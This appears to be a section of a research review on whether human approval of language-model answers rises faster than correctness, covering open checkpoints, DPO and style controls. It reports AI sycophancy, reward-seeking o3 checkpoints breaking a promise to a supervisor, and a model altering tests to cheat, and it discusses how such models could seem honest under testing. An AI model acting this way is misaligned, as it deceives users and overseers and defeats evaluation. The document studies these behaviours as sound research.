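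These results are only suggestive about how people would judge the answers. Lu and colleagues found that AI checkers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so some of the fall from 68% to 17% may reflect similarity between their solutions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that even models from different families make correlated mistakes when judging the same claims, though less so than models from the same family. People don't share a model's training, and they can look things up or run a program. But they also get tired and run out of time, so fluent explanations may persuade them more easily than they would persuade a model.

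Zhu and colleagues compared their AI judges with 19 students on 40 mathematics problems. The judges and students agreed moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was too small to show whether stronger models' errors fooled the students more often.

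A larger human study could use the same method of sampling many attempts at each question. This would provide more matched errors, because even a release that is usually right will fail many questions at least once in 64 attempts. Researchers would need to report how often each release made each error, since users will rarely see a mistake that occurs only once in 64 attempts.

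## Can open models show how the gap developed in the past?

A study that begins now would have to wait for several new releases to show a trend. Researchers can't easily extend it backwards with commercial models, because developers withdraw old versions, which then can't be asked new questions. Old ratings survive, but they came from different raters, who used the standards of their time. Developers also keep most details of training secret, so researchers couldn't trace a change between two old releases to a cause.

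Open models avoid most of these problems. Anyone can download one and run it years later, and some developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training along with the data. One panel can then judge answers from all the versions in the same session, on the same questions, so changes in the raters can't be mistaken for changes in the answers. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints this way, but they had trained both for the experiment. The panel would still apply today's standards, so its ratings would show how the answers changed but not how readers would have judged them at the time.

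### The stages of training

1. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Some developers add a mid-training phase on a smaller, better selection of text.
2. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample answers.
3. In *preference tuning*, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. RLHF does this through a reward model. Most open families use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.
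4. In *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as having the right final number.

DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward, r = k·ln(p/p₀), where p is the answer's current probability under the model, p₀ is its probability before this stage of training, and k is a constant. It fits these rewards to the pairs with the same formula that links a reward model's scores to votes. If k is 1 and training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the formula gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning. A larger difference between the two rewards always fits the pair better, so the formula has no built-in stopping point.

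### Families with public checkpoints

Pythia, a series of base models, includes many checkpoints from pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses 34 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, spaced logarithmically up to step 1,000 and evenly after that to step 143,000. Such checkpoints can show how knowledge develops, but base models give few answers that a rater could approve.

For approval, the families with post-training checkpoints are more useful:

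| Family | Stages released after pretraining | Source of the preference judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | SFT, DPO | AI judge |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | AI judge |
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | AI judge |
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | AI judge, or a rule that the larger model's answer is better |
| Nemotron-Cascade | SFT, RLHF, reinforcement learning | Reward model trained partly on human judgments |

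OLMo and Tülu come from the Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announces the release of OLMo 2's full training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Tülu 3 is less open because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public. Among newer families, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints from every major stage, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers open data and models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

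Preference tuning in most of these families did not use human votes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes taking many of the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Human taste still had some influence, because the team picked its final checkpoints partly by "vibe tests", in which people read the answers and chose the model they liked. Nemotron-Cascade is the better choice for studying training on human votes, and its RLHF checkpoint is among those that *Coopshift* (2026) lists as released.

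### A retrospective study

1. Researchers choose a family with a checkpoint after every stage and a clear account of what each stage trained. They record the exact version of each file, as *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) does, because developers can replace files.
2. They search the published training data for the test questions and drop any they find.
3. Every checkpoint answers the remaining questions with a short explanation, under the same length limit. Base models need a few worked examples first, and researchers count their non-answers separately.
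4. Researchers score the answers, then select matched errors and a random sample of right answers.
5. One panel judges these in random order without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. No rater sees two answers to the same question.
6. Researchers calculate C, T, F and G for each checkpoint and compare F on the matched errors of neighbouring ones.

Small models often get factual questions wrong, which makes it easier to find questions that every checkpoint fails. After each of its three post-training stages, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct got 16.5%, 20.7% and 14.1% right on PopQA, a set of factual questions. All three checkpoints must therefore have failed at least 48.7% of the questions, even if no two got the same one right. At that rate, 1,000 questions would supply at least 487 matched errors, enough to measure F to within ±5 points. The checkpoints also share one pretraining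 run, so stale knowledge should explain little of any difference between them.

The panel could also rate the finished models from successive generations, such as OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. This comparison would be closer to the history of a commercial product, but almost everything about the model changes at once from one generation to the next.

### What a difference between neighbours could mean

| Comparison | Intended change | Other possible reasons for a rise in F |
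|---|---|---|
| Base model and SFT | Answers resemble the samples | Fewer non-answers, or a style copied from whoever wrote the samples |
| SFT and preference tuning | Answers resemble the chosen ones more than the rejected ones | Longer answers, or habits of the models that wrote the pairs |
| Preference tuning and reinforcement learning | More answers pass the checks | Remaining errors on harder questions, or other rewards mixed in |

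Matching errors accounts for the harder questions but not for other differences. Answer length is a likely cause of rising approval at the preference stage. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of Olmo 3's AI-judged pairs. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data, so a model family without such a limit might show a larger rise in approval.

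The stages can also overlap. Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning starts from a model already fine-tuned to reason at length, so comparing the result with the base model measures the effect of two rounds of SFT. Its reinforcement learning includes general chat as well as mathematics and code, and an AI judge scores the chat answers. Olmo 3 also has versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which researchers could use to study that stage without SFT or DPO.

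Published scores show approval by AI judges rising at the preference stage. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, rose from 21.8 after SFT to 43.3 after DPO, then fell to 40.9 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 65.1% to 79.6% and then 87.3%, while its accuracy on PopQA rose and then fell below its starting point. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RLHF added 18 to 20 points on ArenaHard, another AI-judged test, 9 to 11 points on programming problems, and only 0.1 to 0.3 on the knowledge test MMLU. None of these figures gives G, because the AI judges and the correctness tests used different questions. A study restricted to one kind of question could also reach the opposite conclusion about correctness from a study restricted to another.

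### Confident errors in Zephyr and Tülu 3

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed wrong answers through the training stages of Zephyr and Tülu 3. Each checkpoint answered the same 22,267 factual questions. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
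|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Confident right answers increased too, but more slowly, so high confidence became a weaker sign of a right answer.

In Zephyr, the count went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer answers, in which ordinary words that could have been different lower the average. Wrong answers averaged 3 tokens in the base model, 12.5 after SFT and 41 after DPO. An average over a whole sentence is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the wrong name. Tülu 3's answers stayed at about three tokens, so its figures are more informative.

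The researchers blame DPO's lack of a stopping point for much of the rise. When they trained a Mistral model with DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. But the model made 1,615 such errors before the first pass, so that pass added only 15. The lack of a stopping point may not be enough to explain the much larger rise in Tülu 3.

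The paper's tables also conflict. They give the Llama 3.1 base model 23, 38 or 63 confident errors. One table shows accuracy falling from 55% in the base model to 46% in Meta's instruction-tuned version, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions. We therefore can't use the paper to tell whether post-training raised or lowered correctness.

*The Alignment Paradox* measures the models' confidence, not human approval. A rater would see the same three-token answer whether the model had given it a probability of 0.5 or 0.99, so confident errors could become 13 times as common, as they did in Tülu 3, without any change in F.

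### Sycophancy at each stage

Several studies have traced sycophancy through the same families, with conflicting results. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and the smaller SmolLM3. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged, Olmo 3 went from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a rise from 12% to 32% between the same two stages.

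Yang and colleagues used mathematics and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalated to citing sources, while Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. The size of a training stage's effect therefore depends heavily on the questions and on what the user says, even when the checkpoints are identical.

The effect of preference tuning on sycophancy also depends on the training data. Blank and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 on pairs in which a large model had written the chosen answers and a small one the rejected answers, and sycophancy reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, although almost none of the pairs showed a user disputing an answer. Tülu 3's official preference stage slightly reduced sycophancy, but replacing its data with pairs from the same two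 models more than doubled it. Researchers therefore need to know where the pairs came from before they attribute an effect to preference tuning in general.

Researchers can separate the effect of the training method from that of the data by training the same model in several ways on the same examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter model and finds that DPO and reinforcement learning made its confidence less accurate, while SFT did not. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also controls the order of the training stages and the mix of data in each. A study of approval could use either design and have people rate the models' answers.

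*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every base model tested already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, so base models aren't a neutral starting point. Giving up a correct answer when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" was mostly absent before post-training but had appeared by the SFT stage. DPO then reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

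In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. In Olmo 3, the extra chance of dropping a verdict when the user disagreed rose from 24 to 59 percentage points early in mid-training, when the data began to include instructions. But a finished model's own later training mainly determined which questions it yielded on. Models from the same base could yield equally often but on different questions, so a rating study should compare F question by question as well as on average.

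None of these studies asked people which answers they believed. The 2026 paper *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* comes closer, since it had assessors compare a model trained with SFT alone against one that also had DPO. The advantage for DPO was statistically inconclusive. No published study appears to have measured human approval against verified answers across the checkpoints of a model family.

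### Would the results apply to leading models?

Stronger closed models wrote some of the open families' training data. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older sample answers in Olmo 3's training data with ones from GPT-4.1. If human ratings had shaped GPT-4.1's style, Olmo 3 could have picked up that style during SFT. A study would then find the rise in F at SFT and little change at preference tuning, even though human approval was the original cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such an influence on sycophancy.

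Most of the checkpoints in these studies also have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Such models may be too weak to produce the arguments that make a leading model's errors convincing. Yao and colleagues found that suggestions in a prompt affected models of up to 72 billion parameters in much the same way, but they tested how models treat users' claims, not how well models persuade. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 would allow a better check.

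Some habits of commercial models barely appear in open checkpoints. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin writing tic in answers to the same prompts and found it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in commercial models, but at most 1.4 times in 12 open checkpoints. If features like this affect approval, F could rise among commercial releases even if it stayed flat across every open checkpoint.

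## When does a widening gap show that models have learned to look convincing?

Suppose approval rises faster than correctness across several commercial releases. People might draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the last:

1. Wrong answers now convince more people.
2. Training on human approval caused this.
3. The model pursues approval as such, even where approval and correctness conflict.

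The gap alone supports at most the first claim, and sometimes it doesn't support even that one. Suppose a release is right 60% of the time, and raters accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Raters then approve 64% of all answers, so the gap is four points. If the only change in the next release is that raters accept 90% of its right answers, the gap grows to ten points, although the false approval rate, F, is still 40%.

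The first claim therefore needs a rise in F. Even then, the cause may lie outside the answers.

### Justified trust

A rater who knows that a model is usually right should accept more of its answers, including more of its wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect by multiplying the prior odds that an answer is right by the likelihood ratio, which is how often right answers have the features the rater noticed, divided by how often wrong answers do.

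Suppose a rater notices a vague citation in an answer, and vague citations are four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the odds that the answer is right fall to a quarter of what they were. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, which is a 27% chance of being right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they fall from 9 to 2.25, which is a 69% chance. A rater who approves any answer that is more likely right than wrong should reject the first model's answer and approve the second's, even if the text is identical.

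The signal detection model extends this to all of a release's answers. The best threshold for such a rater is c = −ln(C/(1 − C))/d′. If d′ is 1.5 for both releases, the results are:

| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate, C | 60% | 90% |
| True approval rate, T | 85% | 99% |
| False approval rate, F | 32% | 76% |
| Gap, G | +3 points | +6 points |
| Raters' verdicts that are correct | 78% | 91% |

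F more than doubles even though release 2's errors are no harder to spot. The raters are also right to become more trusting, because if they had kept the threshold that suited release 1, only 83% of their verdicts on release 2 would have been correct.

A track record can change F in practice, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found with 420 students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one part of the experiment, each hint from an AI assistant consisted only of "The correct answer is" and one of two options. The fifth hint was always wrong and concerned a question the student had already answered correctly and confidently. Among students who learned the right answer after each question, 25% accepted this false hint if the first four had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, 19% and 16% accepted it, which is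 not a clear difference. The wording of the hints can't explain the result because it was always the same, but the groups had only 39 to 61 people each, so the sizes of the effects are rough estimates.

Jones and colleagues also found that trust in AI advisers tended to start high and fall when people saw errors. A better release might therefore raise F mainly because its users see fewer errors.

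To test whether justified trust explains a rise in F, researchers can hide which release wrote each answer, show the same share of wrong answers from every release, and give no feedback until the ratings are finished. If F still rises, the raters' knowledge of the model's record isn't the reason. A second group could judge the same answers with labels, some swapped so that an old release's answer appears under the new release's name. If F depends on the label rather than on which release wrote the answer, reputation is responsible. Raters may still recognise a release by its style, so researchers should ask them to guess which release wrote each answer.

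People ordinarily know which model they are asking, so F measured with the true model names shown is a better estimate of how often users accept errors. Hiding the names makes the test less like ordinary use, but it makes F a better measure of whether the answers have changed.

### Style control on Arena

A release may also gain approval through its presentation, by writing longer, tidier or friendlier answers. Arena estimates this from its votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form, the probability that answer a beats answer b becomes

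1/(1 + e^−(β_a − β_b + γz))

where β_a and β_b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between the answers, and γ measures how much style affects votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. If γ were 1, the longer answer from two equally strong models would win 50.5% of votes in the first case and 58% in the second.

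The researchers controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest effect. With the controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Arena later added controls for emojis and tone. It used a language model to sort answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Under the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

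Both analyses are observational. Controlling for length may remove some real quality, because an answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and better. The list of features is also incomplete. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained directly on texts and people's preferences with models that used only criteria someone could state. The models limited to stated criteria fell short of the others by 8% to 26% on mathematics tasks and 8% to 28% on software tasks.

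Votes also don't show whether style makes people accept errors. Researchers could test this by fitting the same kind of regression to verdicts, separately for right and wrong answers. But if a new release misleads people by writing at length, adjusting for length will remove the effect they are looking for. They would therefore need the unadjusted figure to see whether wrong answers convince more people, and the adjusted one to see whether something other than length has changed.

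### Changing the form and keeping the claim

Experiments can avoid the confounding in Arena's data by presenting the same answer in different forms. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of a prepared AI response. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

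| Form of the response | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

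Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with these 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. A release that only stopped contradicting itself might therefore raise F by more than ten points, though the questions also differed between the two groups of explanations.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that when AI advice came with a text explanation, people with no experience of AI moved towards the AI's suggestion almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations raised confidence without improving people's judgment. They also varied how sure the model sounded. For the same answers, confidence was highest with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure".

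So far, changes in form have mostly raised approval of right and wrong answers together. But comparing the two rises in percentage points can mislead. If T is 95% and F is 40%, lowering the raters' threshold by half a standard deviation raises T by only 3 points and F by 20, even though raters can tell right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before. Researchers should compare the changes in z(T) and z(F) instead. The new form has made errors harder to tell from right answers only if z(F) rises more than z(T).

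Assertive writing may make answers look more correct than they are. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to answer either cautiously or with authority, then compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. But the prompts also changed the content. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in them.

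AI judges can also miss a false claim because of the text around it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) placed the same altered claim, such as "always" in place of "often", either in an otherwise unchanged passage or in a broader rewrite. Four AI judges wrongly approved the rewrites 23 to 60 percentage points more often. One judge flagged the change as minor and approved the passage anyway. With a checklist, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, while the fourth still approved 19 of 80.

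More confident wording doesn't always win approval, though. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six AI reviewers score 504 research papers and rewritten versions of them. All six gave lower scores to versions that sounded less confident. Two gave higher scores to versions that sounded more confident, two gave lower scores, and two showed no clear change.

To compare two releases, researchers could rewrite each release's answers in the other's form. Raters would then judge both originals and both rewrites of each matched error. Presentation explains the rise if F depends on the form, while something in the content explains it if F depends on which release supplied the argument.

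The rewrites must keep the original claims and their degree of certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), people compared two wordings of the same scientific finding and marked which sounded more confident, without knowing that a language model had written one. The same comparison would show whether a rewrite had accidentally changed the certainty.

### Did training on approval cause it?

Testing the second claim requires models that differ only in what their training rewarded. Researchers can make copies of one checkpoint and train them on the same prompts for the same number of steps, rewarding some copies for approval and others for verified correctness. They need several copies for each reward, because two training runs can differ by chance. Wen and colleagues included a small version of this comparison, in which F rose much less under the correctness reward.

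Suppose F on matched errors starts at 40%, then rises to 60% in the copies trained on approval and 45% in those trained on correctness. The choice of reward accounts for 15 points of the 20-point rise in the approval-trained copies. The other five come from something both kinds of training share, such as a tendency towards longer answers.

Varying the amount of preference training gives further evidence. Training for longer would also change a model's fluency and the length of its answers, so it is better to fix the total number of steps and vary the mix. Copies of the model could be trained on approval for none, a quarter, half, and all of their steps. If training on approval is the cause, F should rise with the share of steps devoted to it.

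Researchers could also train some copies of the model on ratings from people who had three minutes, and others on ratings from people who had sources and no time limit. If F rises only in the first group, the problem is hurried judgment, which developers could fix while still using human ratings.

The evidence from released models is much weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that answers people rated higher also tended to be more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. The researchers call this preliminary, since the models came from different companies and varied in many other ways.

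The experimental Llama 4 Maverick is another suggestive case. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model later fell in the rankings when Arena controlled for tone, as would be expected if tuning for votes had made its tone more appealing. But Arena didn't measure whether the model's wrong answers fooled more people. Meta also released a standard version, so comparing F for the two versions on the same questions would be a more direct test, if both are still available.

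### Does the model pursue approval?

Training can make wrong answers convincing without the model intending it. The third claim is that the model forms beliefs about what will win approval and acts on them. Ordinary behaviour can't settle this claim, because when raters reward correct answers, a model that aims at approval behaves just like one that aims at correctness.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and at greater length in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader here is the automated process that scores the model's output. Their method changes that belief and watches what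 happens:

1. They generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, OpenAI's code grader prefers one programming style, and another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority is the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
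3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

The *grader gap* is the rate of that style in the first copy minus its rate in the second. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. Reversing the preferences matters because a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since models sometimes recognised that as a test.

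They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader gap grew from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

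Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. Its average grader gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

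These results make the third claim testable and give one case where reward-seeking increased during training. They don't show that any model seeks the approval of human raters, because the grader was an automated scorer of code and nobody measured C, T or F. They also come from a single training run. If the method found no reward-seeking in another model, that result would be hard to interpret, since the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked and models don't always recall the planted beliefs.

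Even a clear positive result would not prove that a model seeks approval "as such". The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding being changed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that there are also related motives, which carry different risks.

Researchers could apply the same method to persuasion by teaching one copy of a model that raters approve of answers without caveats while users want caveats, and teaching another copy the reverse. People would then judge the wrong answers from both copies. If the first copy left out caveats more often and more people believed its errors, the result would link a model's beliefs about raters to a rise in F.

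### Rival explanations and their tests

Several explanations predict the same changes in C, T and F, so the rates alone seldom identify the cause.

| Explanation | C | T | F | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers are better argued | Any | Little change | Up | Compare identical wrong answers from both releases, in the same form and without names |
| Justified trust | Up | Up | Up | Hide the release and fix the share of wrong answers |
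| Presentation | No change | Up | Up | Rewrite each release's answers in the other's form |
| Remaining errors are on harder questions | Up | Little change or down | Up | Use matched errors |
| Raters are more lenient | No change | Up | Up | Have raters judge stored answers again |
| Fewer non-answers | Any | Little change | Up | Count non-answers separately |
| Faulty answer keys | Near 100% | Little change | Up, towards T | Have experts review every answer marked wrong |
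| Training on approval | Any | Any | Up with the amount of such training | Train copies of one checkpoint on different rewards |
| Pursuit of approval | Any | Any | Any | Change what the model believes raters reward |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A model might write longer answers because it was trained on approval, and people might also trust it more because it is usually right. Researchers then have to vary one factor at a time and report how much of the rise in F disappears.

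### Why a stable or narrowing gap proves little

The gap can narrow while F rises, as in the invented releases, where the gap fell from ten points to four and F rose from 40% to 60%. The share of approved answers that are wrong, (1 − C)·F/A, fell from 33% to 14%. Someone who acts on approved answers is therefore safer with the second release, but someone whose job is to catch the remaining errors will miss a larger share of them.

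Stricter rating can also hide an increase in how convincing wrong answers are, and F has little room to rise if raters already accept most wrong answers.

A stable gap also doesn't rule out that training on human ratings taught the model to look convincing. The ratings may have made its errors more convincing while later training on checkable tasks made them rarer. Detecting this would require comparing the model with a copy that skipped the training on ratings.

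The third claim is the hardest to rule out. If raters check carefully, the easiest way to win their approval may be to answer correctly, so a model that pursued approval would show little or no gap. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have seemed mostly honest to anyone who tested it only under that belief.
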